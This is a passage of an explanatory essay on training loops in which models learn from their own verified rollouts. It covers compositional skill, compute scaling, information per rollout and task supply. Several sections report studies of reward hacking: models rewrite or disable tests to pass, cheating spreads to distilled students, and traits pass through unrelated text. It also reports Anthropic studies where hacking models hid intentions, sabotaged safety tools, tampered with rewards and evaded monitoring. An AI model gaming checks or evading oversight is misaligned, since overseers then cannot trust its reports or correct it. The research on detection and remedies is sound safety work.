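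Whether this counts as a new ability depends on the number of attempts allowed. At the start, the model would have less than a 3% chance of solving such a task in 256 attempts, so it would nearly always fail a pass@256 test. With 100,000 attempts, it would almost certainly succeed. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random text would also eventually contain a correct solution, so they limited their tests to numbers of attempts that a developer could practically run.

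The argument holds only if the model tries to combine the steps, and experiments have given conflicting results about when it does. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of small algebra problems. Reinforcement learning extended the model's skill to chains of three to five parts only if its earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Without those, the model had every individual skill but did not improve at all. The models that Wang and colleagues trained needed no chained examples, but they had already gone through general pre-training and, in most cases, instruction training, which may have taught them to work through several steps.

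The safest course is to include some combined tasks in training. In *Composition-RL* (2026), adding two-part problems raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems from 46.4% to 73.7%, with gains for three other model sizes. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that practice on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while practice on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks. Polu and colleagues' results on artificial inequalities fit this pattern, since their prover reached the deepest combinations only after learning from shallower ones.

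Narrowing works against this process because later rounds depend on problems that the model solves only occasionally. If a problem's success rate falls from 0.02 to 0.001, as in the two-problem example, the chance of at least one success in 32 rollouts drops from 48% to 3%. A developer who plans only one round may accept that in exchange for better single answers, but one who plans several has reason to stop each run early, concentrate on problems with few successes, and keep the rare solutions for the next model.

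## Flaws that pass from one generation to the next

A rare success on a hard problem helps the next model only if the success is real. A programming agent that can't fix a bug may be able to rewrite the test that detects it, and a verifier that only runs the tests will accept the result. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns the reward without doing the task. Over-optimizing a reward model is the same problem with a learned score. The rollout-and-distillation loop also trains the next model on the accepted cheat.

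### Cheating that the verifier accepts

Suppose 2% of a model's rollouts cheat and always pass, while honest rollouts pass 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 rollouts, 20 cheat, and 196 of the 980 honest ones pass. The cheating rollouts therefore make up 20 of the 216 accepted rollouts, or 9.3%.

A student that matched this set perfectly would pass every time, and its share of cheats would stay at 9.3%. Real students fall short of that. If honest attempts pass at a rate s, each round of selection multiplies the ratio of cheats to honest rollouts by 1/s. With s stuck at 20%, and a student that cheats as often as its training data does, the ratio grows fivefold each round:

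| Round | Rollouts that cheat | Rollouts that pass | Rollouts that really solve the task | Cheats among accepted rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 22% | 20% | 9% |
| 2 | 9% | 27% | 18% | 34% |
| 3 | 34% | 47% | 13% | 72% |
| 4 | 72% | 77% | 6% | 93% |

The pass rate more than triples while the model gets worse at the task. If honest attempts had improved to 40% by the second round, cheats would make up 20% of that round's accepted set instead of 34%, so real progress slows the growth in the share of cheats. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that a developer can't detect the problem from the training record alone, even if it includes every rollout, label and gradient, and needs some information about correctness from outside the verifier.

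Cheats make up a larger share of the accepted rollouts on harder problems. The share is 4% where honest attempts succeed half the time and 95% where they succeed once in a thousand attempts. With 32 rollouts per task, the chance of at least one cheat is 48%, so nearly half of the problems that the model can't solve would still yield a "solution". Capping the number of solutions per task, or concentrating on rarely solved problems, gives these false solutions more weight.

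*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured how a few cheats in training data spread. The model had to solve a puzzle by combining given numbers to reach a target. It could edit both the solution file and the test file, and a separate check showed whether it had really solved the puzzle. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 16,000 rollouts, and sometimes rewrote the test when it found no solution. The team fine-tuned smaller models on the 15,599 rollouts that passed, about 1.2% of which were cheats. It then trained those models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for passing the editable tests.

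Without the fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was not one of them, but after the fine-tuning its cheating rate reached 96.3%. Even after it, two smaller models stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated.

Qwen2.5-7B almost always disabled the test, while a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat on its own changed the target number. The examples may therefore have taught a particular method as well as a tendency to cheat. The cheating also carried over to HumanEval, where a monitoring model judged 38% of Qwen2.5-7B's test-passing solutions to be cheats, up from 3%.

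### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

Correct labels don't always prevent this. Developers often generate rollouts with one prompt and train on them with another, as STaR does when it deletes the hint that led the model to the answer. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, found that changing the prompt in this way can pass on a tendency to cheat through honest answers alone. They used three steps:

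1. GPT-4o-mini solved programming problems that each came with several test cases, one of them wrong. A system prompt told it to pass the tests even if it had to write a special case for the wrong one. It did so 28% of the time.
2. The team sampled ten solutions per problem and selected honest ones. A language model judged each solution, and the researchers manually removed two or three cheats that it had missed. This left 146 examples.
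3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the examples without the system prompt.

On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated significantly more than the original. Training on honest solutions with the system prompt left in place made it cheat less. According to Azarbal and colleagues, training with the changed prompt produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on solutions that all cheated. A reader of the post objected that the ordinary training kept the prompt that asked for cheating, so the model may have learned to cheat only when asked.

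The likely cause is the reasoning before the answers. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one of them was wrong in 20%. In one example, it considered adding a condition to satisfy the wrong test, then wrote a correct function. Fine-tuning made the whole text more likely, including the reasoning about cheating.

The team also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's examples. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often to begin with. But in every model, removing the prompt led to more cheating than keeping it. This suggests that the examples' readable content caused at least part of the effect. The team did not test the explanation directly by training on the answers without the reasoning. They think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

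### Traits carried by unrelated text

A trait can also pass through text that has nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A system prompt tells a teacher model that it loves a particular animal, and the teacher then continues sequences of three-digit numbers. A filter removes anything that isn't a number in the right format. A student that starts from the same model, without the system prompt, learns to reproduce 10,000 of these sequences. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the student's rate of naming the wolf as its favorite animal rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

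Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but only for some animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. It mostly failed when teacher and student came from different base models. They also proved a result that helps explain why. If both models start from the same parameters, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, can't make the student worse by the teacher's loss (summarized in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026).

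A simplified version of the argument is short. Let L be a loss that is low when a model names owls, and suppose that the teacher took one small step of size ε to reduce it, changing its parameters by −ε∇L. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in parameters into a change in the model's outputs on the number sequences. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by −εJ∇L. If the student takes a gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its own parameters change by −ηεJᵀJ∇L, and its loss on owls changes by

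−ηε |J∇L|²,

which is never positive. The text doesn't have to mention owls, because the same parameters affect both owls and numbers. If the two models started from different parameters, the expression would contain two different matrices and could have either sign. The result covers only small steps, and it allows the effect to be zero.

Loops that reuse one base model meet this condition. If training continues from the latest model, the student starts as a copy of its teacher and already has the teacher's traits. If training restarts from the base model, teacher and student still descend from the same checkpoint, so imitation may move the student's parameters in the same direction that the teacher's moved. DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into Qwen and Llama models did not meet the condition, because the teacher and students had different base models.

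Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They trained their students with LoRA, which freezes the model's parameters and learns a small addition to them. The effect was strongest at intermediate sizes of this addition and disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. It also depended on the prompt. The student that named wolves 50.4% of the time did so 12.9% of the time with an empty system prompt. Developers who train every parameter may therefore see little of the effect. However, Cloud and colleagues found it most reliable with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works.

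Traits can also pass through filtered text written in ordinary language. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used paraphrases and found strong transmission for two of five traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students sometimes acquire a related trait instead of the teacher's, so tests for the teacher's exact trait may miss some cases.

More serious traits can pass in the same way. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful answers about medicine or sports. This raised its rate of misaligned answers (coherent but unsafe, untruthful or unhelpful) from 6.7% to 83.3%. Fresh copies of the original then learned from this teacher on harmless questions:

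| Training method | Varied everyday questions | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |

The mathematics set had more than six times as many examples but transferred much less. This is somewhat reassuring for reasoning models, whose rollouts are mostly technical. The on-policy result matters for merged models such as DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, whose developers used the on-policy method. These experiments used LoRA, so transfer rates could be lower when developers train all the parameters.

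A judge can pass a trait to a student model even through a single score per rollout. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), small models wrote lists of numbers or invented words, and a judge with a favorite animal scored them. After GRPO training, the student's preference had moved towards the judge's animal in 17 of 48 settings. The effect was small, with a typical shift changing the relative probability of two animals' names by about 7%.

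### Whether inherited traits fade or grow

Vo and colleagues followed a trait through ten generations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, trained a fresh copy of the original model on number sequences the owl-preferring model had generated, and repeated the process with each new model. The first model mentioned owls in every answer about animals, the next in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model didn't mention them in any of 300 answers. The results come from three chains, and the team chose two of them because their first models produced many usable sequences, so a typical chain might lose the trait sooner.

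The team also measured how far each model's internal activations had moved in the direction of the first model's. In a later layer, the tenth generation kept 57.5% of the original shift. When the researchers removed the usual system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but part of the internal shift remained. Testing behavior under the wrong prompt could therefore miss an inherited trait.

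Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested traits visible in the text, including sycophancy and superstitious optimism. When each generation was fine-tuned from the original model, traits mostly persisted or faded. In one set of 270 runs, only 12 showed clear growth. Traits grew reliably when the team continued from the latest model and used DPO to train it to prefer its predecessor's replies to the original model's. This growth mostly disappeared when they restarted from the original model in every round.

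So traits that earn no reward tend to persist or fade, while rewarded traits can grow, as the cheats do in the 2% example. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless case in its production models, a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, to the training for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined, the personality's reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned these creatures.

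The habit spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI describes a loop in which rewarded rollouts containing the words became fine-tuning data, which made the words still more common. It found many examples containing the words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. This is strong circumstantial evidence that GPT-5.5 inherited the habit, although OpenAI reports no version of the model trained without those examples.

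### From cheating to other misbehavior

Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, tested whether learning to cheat also changes how a model behaves elsewhere. As The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* explains, the researchers gave a pre-trained model hints about how to manipulate rewards, then trained it in real programming environments from Claude's development. The model learned to cheat and, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, also hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety tools, none of which the researchers had trained it to do.

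Askin and colleagues cite the study as a case in which filtering out the episodes of cheating did not remove the misalignment from the model trained afterwards. Azarbal and colleagues found a similar result on a small scale, but in the study Askin and colleagues cite, the behavior was far removed from the original task.

Three measures worked: preventing the cheating, making safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable. Rewarding a model for cheating against instructions also teaches it to disobey, and inoculation prompting avoids this by giving it permission to cheat. The same effect would explain why strict prompts against cheating made sabotage and lying more likely. Anthropic has since used inoculation prompting in training Claude.

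In Anthropic's August 2026 follow-up, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments the company knew to be hackable. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring. The researchers found no evidence of self-preservation or research sabotage, and the model appeared to pursue reward only within the current task. The range of misbehavior that cheating produces therefore seems to vary between training set-ups. Both studies used environments chosen because models could cheat in them, so neither shows how much misalignment an ordinary training run produces.

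### Remedies

**Better tests** address the flawed verifier directly. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model learned to explain decisions by citing the features behind them. When one reward checked only whether the cited features were sufficient, the model learned to cite eight when three were enough. With an exact check of the explanation, the score on new cases rose from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 in two runs. Tests must also be informative as well as hard to fool, since a reward for the final outcome alone gave no learning signal in 137 of 150 steps.

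**Filtering** works when the flaw is visible. Khalifa and colleagues compared it with other remedies on Qwen2.5-7B, their most susceptible model:

| Remedy | Cheating | Puzzles really solved |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cheats before fine-tuning | near zero | about 78% |
| Reduce the reward for detected cheating | below 20% | recovered and kept rising |
| Mild prompt against editing the tests | below 20% | about 40% |
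| Strict prompt against editing the tests | below 20% | 0% |
| Inoculation prompting | near zero once the instruction was removed | fell early, then partly recovered |

Removing the cheats required an exact check of every example, but only once. The penalty required a program that ran throughout training to detect changes to the files. The penalty reduced cheating on HumanEval from 38% to 15%.

Filtering is much less effective against hidden traits. Askin and colleagues removed misaligned answers during on-policy distillation, discarding 15% to 20% of the rollouts, but the students became just as misaligned as they did without the filter. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) did prevent transmission by removing a direction in the teacher's activations from the training data, but a developer would first have to know which direction to remove.

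**Changing the training prompts** is meant to change what a model learns from its rollouts. The results above differ because Anthropic measured misbehavior outside the task, while Khalifa and colleagues measured cheating and success on the task itself. Azarbal also describes reversing the 2025 experiment by generating rollouts with a prompt that discourages misbehavior, then training on them with a more permissive one. Tests of any such method need varied prompts, since *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide misalignment so that it appears only in certain contexts.

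Giving the student **a different base model** from the teacher's blocks much of the hidden transfer. Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to transfer traits across base models, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges of another model family. Using a different base model offers little protection against flaws that a reader could see in the text, such as the cheats that passed from o4-mini to Qwen models. It also conflicts with on-policy distillation, which needs a teacher similar to the student. That similarity helps the student learn skills efficiently, but it also makes hidden traits easier to inherit.

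## What each further round costs in compute and tasks

Even with a sound verifier and varied rollouts, each further round tends to improve the model less than the last. Each gain takes more compute than the one before, long tasks supply little information per token, and fewer tasks remain that the model can learn from.

### Performance against compute

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how reinforcement learning pays off as compute grows. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and tested it on 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection. The success rate R after an amount of compute C followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

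R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B).

R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling, the rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. M is the compute at which the run has made half its possible gain. B, the efficiency term, sets how steeply the curve rises. The formula assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of problems.

For B = 2, close to the value for the team's final recipe, the curve gives:

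| Compute, as a multiple of M | Share of the possible gain | Added by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | |
| 1 | 50% | 30 points |
| 2 | 80% | 30 points |
| 4 | 94% | 14 points |
| 8 | 98.5% | 4 points |

Going from 4M to 8M takes four times as much extra compute as going from M to 2M, but produces about a seventh of the gain.

The largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as R1-Zero used, but on newer chips. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half.

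Some design choices raised the ceiling, A. Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. The higher precision reduces the mismatch between generation and training, which had also destabilized early runs of MAI-Thinking-1. A different loss function, larger batches, longer rollouts and a larger model also raised the ceiling. The larger model, Llama 4 Scout, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute.

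Larger batches and longer rollouts slowed progress at first, so smaller batches and shorter rollouts would have looked better in a short trial, even though they were the worse choice. Other choices, such as how to average the loss or scale the advantages, mainly changed how fast the model approached its performance ceiling.

Single choices affect the ceiling less once the recipe is good. When Khatri and colleagues reversed one decision at a time in their final recipe, most versions reached a similar ceiling and differed mainly in efficiency. Several of the improvements probably correct the same instability, so the others still correct it when one is removed.

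Results from 2026 show how hard it is to find the ceiling in advance. Some developers use a simpler rule, in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount. This is what the sigmoid looks like near its midpoint, where the share of the possible gain is roughly

1/2 + (B/4) ln(C/M).

With B = 2, the straight line adds 35 points per doubling. That is close to the true 30 points for the first doubling after the midpoint, but after two doublings the line reaches 119% of the gain, which is impossible.

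Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the two rules, a straight line and a sigmoid, on Qwen3-14B-Base. They trained one copy on mathematics and another on mathematics and programming, fitted both rules to the first 200 steps, and continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the total compute. The rules were often nearly indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run leveled off as the sigmoid predicted. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but less so for programming and planning.

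Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty with small models trained to solve chess puzzles in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. Most of their runs ended well before the curve flattened, so they could not estimate its ceiling reliably and used the straight line instead. A developer may therefore have to complete most of a run to learn where further training stops being worthwhile.

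### How much a pass or fail can teach

A verdict carries the most information when it is hardest to predict. If a model succeeds at a rate p, one pass-or-fail result carries on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

Dwarkesh Patel used this formula in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast to explain why reinforcement learning works best on tasks of middling difficulty. The number of tokens the model must write for each bit also depends on the length of the rollouts:

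| Success rate | Bits per rollout | Tokens per bit, 10,000-token rollouts | Tokens per bit, million-token rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 10% or 90% | 0.47 | 21,000 | 2.1 million |
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 | 124,000 | 12 million |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.01 | 877,000 | 88 million |

Pre-training supplies much more information per token than rollouts do. Toby Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that each token of text supplies up to 16 bits early in pre-training and about 3 bits later, while reasoning rollouts of more than 10,000 tokens supply less than 0.0001 bits per token. For agents on tasks that take a person an hour or two, he assumes about a million tokens per attempt, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token. The difference grows as developers train models on longer tasks.

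This limit also applies to fine-tuning on accepted rollouts. The loss is computed on every token, but the model wrote those tokens, so the only new information is which rollouts the verifier accepted. On-policy distillation avoids the limit because the teacher supplies a target for each token. This probably helps explain why it needs far fewer rollouts than reinforcement learning.

Ord gives several reasons for caution. The figures are upper limits, so a model may learn less than they suggest. Partial credit can supply more than one bit per attempt. Whether an attempt succeeded is also nearly always relevant to the task, while much of the text on the internet has little value.

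Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra bases a reply on that last point in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). Reinforcement learning can bring strong gains in as few as ten steps, which would be surprising if only the number of bits mattered. Millidge argues that most of the information in pre-training goes toward predicting words that have little to do with the task, whereas every bit of reward concerns success at it.

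DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose about fivefold, even though its 5.3 million rollouts carried at most 5.3 million bits (about 0.7 megabytes) of information on which answers were right. By comparison, the base model's 14.8 trillion training tokens, at 3 bits each, would have supplied about 44 trillion bits.

Millidge also argues that fine-tuning a model on its own successes works less well than reinforcement learning because the useful signal is lost among the other tokens. The evidence is mixed, since Havrilla and colleagues found that the two methods reached similar scores on school mathematics.

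Millidge accepts that the shortage of bits is an important limit. A model can't learn a language from pass-or-fail results, because learning a language takes far more bits than those results provide. Millidge also agrees with Dwarkesh Patel's essay that reinforcement learning needs a starting model that already succeeds sometimes. Like Ord, Millidge expects the gains to come mostly in the areas developers train on. If so, every new area needs its own tasks.

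In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale*, Ord separately estimates from OpenAI's published benchmark results that matching the gain from 100 times more computation per answer typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. The main evidence is OpenAI's chart for o1. A hundredfold increase in computation per answer raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in training raised it from about 33% to 66%. The same proportional increase in training added about half as many points, so an equal gain requires squaring the factor, from 100 to 10,000.

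Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) replies that the estimate is based on a few points from charts with no numbers on the compute axis. It also notes that the recipe from Khatri and colleagues had more than twice the slope of GRPO on comparable tests, though at much smaller scales. Doubling the slope would reduce the 10,000 to 100, so the estimate depends heavily on the training method.

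The shortage of information can explain the shallow slope only if information becomes scarcer as training goes on, for instance because rollouts get longer or the model has solved most of its tasks. If every gain took 10,000 times more compute than it does in pre-training, the whole curve would move to the right on a logarithmic scale, but its slope would stay the same.

### The supply of tasks

A model learns as little from tasks it always solves as from tasks it never solves. Khatri and colleagues found that problems usually stayed easy once they became easy, so they permanently dropped any problem with a success rate of 90% or more. This raised the performance ceiling in their early comparisons. Qwen-CUA's filter likewise removes tasks the model always passes. Both methods save compute but shrink the task set as the model improves.

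New tasks of the right difficulty are expensive to make. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Dylan Patel and AJ, 2025) gives the example of Qwen3, whose first stage of reinforcement learning used fewer than 4,000 questions. But each question had to be new to the model and as hard as possible while still within its reach, and finding such questions takes many trial attempts. AI companies also hire people with doctorates to write questions and marking schemes.

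Agents need a whole environment, meaning the software in which they act and the program that checks the result. It has to respond quickly, recover from crashes, run many rollouts at once and leave no loopholes. Agents on the open web also run into tests meant to block automated visitors. Computer tasks can last several hours, which slows every training iteration.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured which kind of new data helps most. They varied the number of environments, the number of tasks, and the number of rollouts for each combination of the two. They defined the loss as the negative logarithm of the success rate and fitted

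loss = L∞ + K·D^(−α),

where D is the amount of one kind of data, L∞ is the loss that remains however much of it there is, and α measures how quickly the rest shrinks. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics and programming, the exponents imply:

| What increases | Exponent α | Reduction in the removable loss from a doubling | Increase needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% | 5.4 times |
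| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% | 14 times |
| Rollouts | 0.11 | 7% | 545 times |

Sampling more rollouts on existing tasks is the easiest way to spend more compute, but it helped least. The ranking of options was the same in all 21 settings, which covered five domains, three model families and two algorithms. Goedel-Prover fits this pattern, since it gained much more from new statements than from another round on old ones.

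He and colleagues found that adding tasks brought almost no gain when they used only a few environments. Adding a new "world", such as a software repository or an app that the model had not seen, helped most, with an exponent of 0.44. Changing the tools or rules within an existing world had an exponent of 0.28, about the same as adding tasks.

Under the formula, a tenfold increase in the total budget should go toward about 2.2 times as many environments, 1.9 times as many tasks, 1.3 times as many rollouts per task and a model 1.8 times as large. Dividing the budget this way was up to 1.7 times as compute-efficient as the usual practice of mainly adding rollouts. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, so the exact proportions may not hold for the leading models.

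Adding training environments also has diminishing returns. *Agent-World* (2026) reports that average scores on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with 1,978. The largest gains came before the number of environments reached 500, and later additions helped less.

*Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026) finds that the ceiling rises with the number of apps and with the number and complexity of the data sets behind each task. A formula that included these factors predicted the results of the largest training runs with an average error of 0.029, versus 0.171 for one that used only the number of rollouts. The ceiling of a sigmoid fitted to one set of tasks therefore does not limit what a later round can reach with different tasks.

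### Tasks that models write or make harder

Developers can reuse solved tasks by having a program make them harder. *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) tests this on existing benchmarks, and success rates fell on the harder versions in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark. On Claw-Eval-Live, Claude Opus 5's success rate fell from 86.7% to 28.6% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 82.9% to 5.7%.

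Whether this increase in difficulty helps training depends on the model. If every task had the model's average success rate, the information in each attempt would rise from 0.57 to 0.86 bits for Claude Opus 5, but fall from 0.66 to 0.32 bits for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The weaker model would learn more from a smaller increase in difficulty.

Models can also write new problems, as in the 2025 methods Absolute Zero and R-Zero. This provides an endless supply of questions, but each one still needs a reliable answer. If the model's own majority answer serves as the label, the labels become less reliable as the problems get harder, and the harder problems are the ones that would teach the model most. Suppose a model attempts each problem nine times and always gives either the right answer or the same wrong one. The majority is right 99.9% of the time when each attempt has a 90% chance of being right,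 73% when the chance is 60%, and 27% when it is 40%.

Running a program can give exact answers to some programming problems, which removes this obstacle. The model may still run short of new kinds of problem, because it writes them from what it has already learned. Results from He and colleagues suggest that adding more tasks within the same few environments would soon stop helping.

He and colleagues also measured how much synthetic data a training set can contain before performance starts to collapse. The limits were about 9.4 synthetic environments, 3.4 synthetic tasks and 1.4 synthetic rollouts for every real one of the same kind. They relate this order to how closely each kind of data is tied to facts outside the model. A developer can therefore add many generated environments to a real collection, but needs more real ones to keep expanding it.

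### Whether the loop compounds

The loop compounds if each better model reduces the compute needed for the next gain by a larger factor than the gain's added difficulty increases it. Where performance follows the straight-line rule, equal gains might each take ten times as much compute as the last. Each generation would then have to make compute ten times as productive to keep the amount used per round constant.

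A better model does make some parts of the loop more efficient. If its success rate on a set of hard tasks rises from 1% to 10%, each rollout carries almost six times as much information. Patel and AJ point out that a model that reasons better also judges other rollouts better, so it can improve the rewards for the next round.

Shen and colleagues measured part of this effect in the chess experiments. They trained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters on human games, then on puzzles by reinforcement learning. Models with more pre-training started the puzzles at a higher level and improved faster per unit of reinforcement learning compute. The rate of improvement rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of pre-training tokens. The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics.

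This is good evidence that a stronger start makes later training more productive. But the stronger start came from more human games or text, not from an earlier round of the loop. Speed also grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each equal increase in speed requires multiplying the data, and this effect alone would not produce runaway growth.

Costs also fall between model generations. Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year, partly because developers distill large models into smaller ones. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach the same score that December. Cheaper models can generate more rollouts for the same money. However, Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities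 of distilled models. The price estimate is also for a fixed level of capability, while the next round has to improve on the best model.

Models can also speed up the loop by doing the research behind it. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), Nathan Lambert argues that this help is real but loses efficiency as it grows, so progress will look more linear than exponential. Lambert expects agents to be good at improving a single number, such as a test loss, but not at balancing the many goals of a leading model, and expects people to remain a bottleneck because they decide which projects get compute and have to direct the agents.

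Lambert illustrates the limits of running many agents with Amdahl's law. If a share f of the work can run in parallel on n agents, the speed-up is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n).

With f = 0.9, 10 agents make the work 5.3 times faster and 100 make it 9.2 times faster, but even 10,000 can't make it more than 10 times faster. This limit holds only if f stays fixed, and would double to 20 if better models could also take over half of the remaining work.

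A reader of Lambert's essay objected that better models will write better training data, and that such data is almost unlimited in mathematics. The objection is strongest where an exact verifier exists, as for formal proofs, and weaker where every new skill needs a new environment.

Agents that rewrite their own code while the underlying model stays the same provide a small test of whether improvements compound. *Who evaluates the evaluator* (University of Cambridge, 2026) reports that such systems improve for a while and then level off. Where they stop depends on how good the system is and how well its developers measure improvement. The rollout loop similarly stops improving when its tasks no longer distinguish a better model from a worse one.

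In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason why superintelligent AI might not have transformed the world by 2036. Their answers are therefore the best case against rapid self-improvement, not necessarily their forecasts:

- John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, pointed to the places where models have poor judgement or can't check themselves well. A model that writes far more code than a person still does not make a researcher 100 times more productive.
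- Millidge suggested that models might master every benchmark and training environment without carrying those skills into real work. Millidge thought this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already generalizes to some extent.
- Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, said it depends on how far today's methods are from the best possible learning system.

The evaluation group METR (2026) proposes measuring how much research agents can do economically by their "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become better value than agents. The comparison estimates what each can achieve for a given amount spent on labor, tokens and experiments. METR tests the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. If the horizon grows with each generation, agents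 can take on larger research projects at a lower cost than people, but the loop compounds only if those savings outpace the rising cost of each further improvement.
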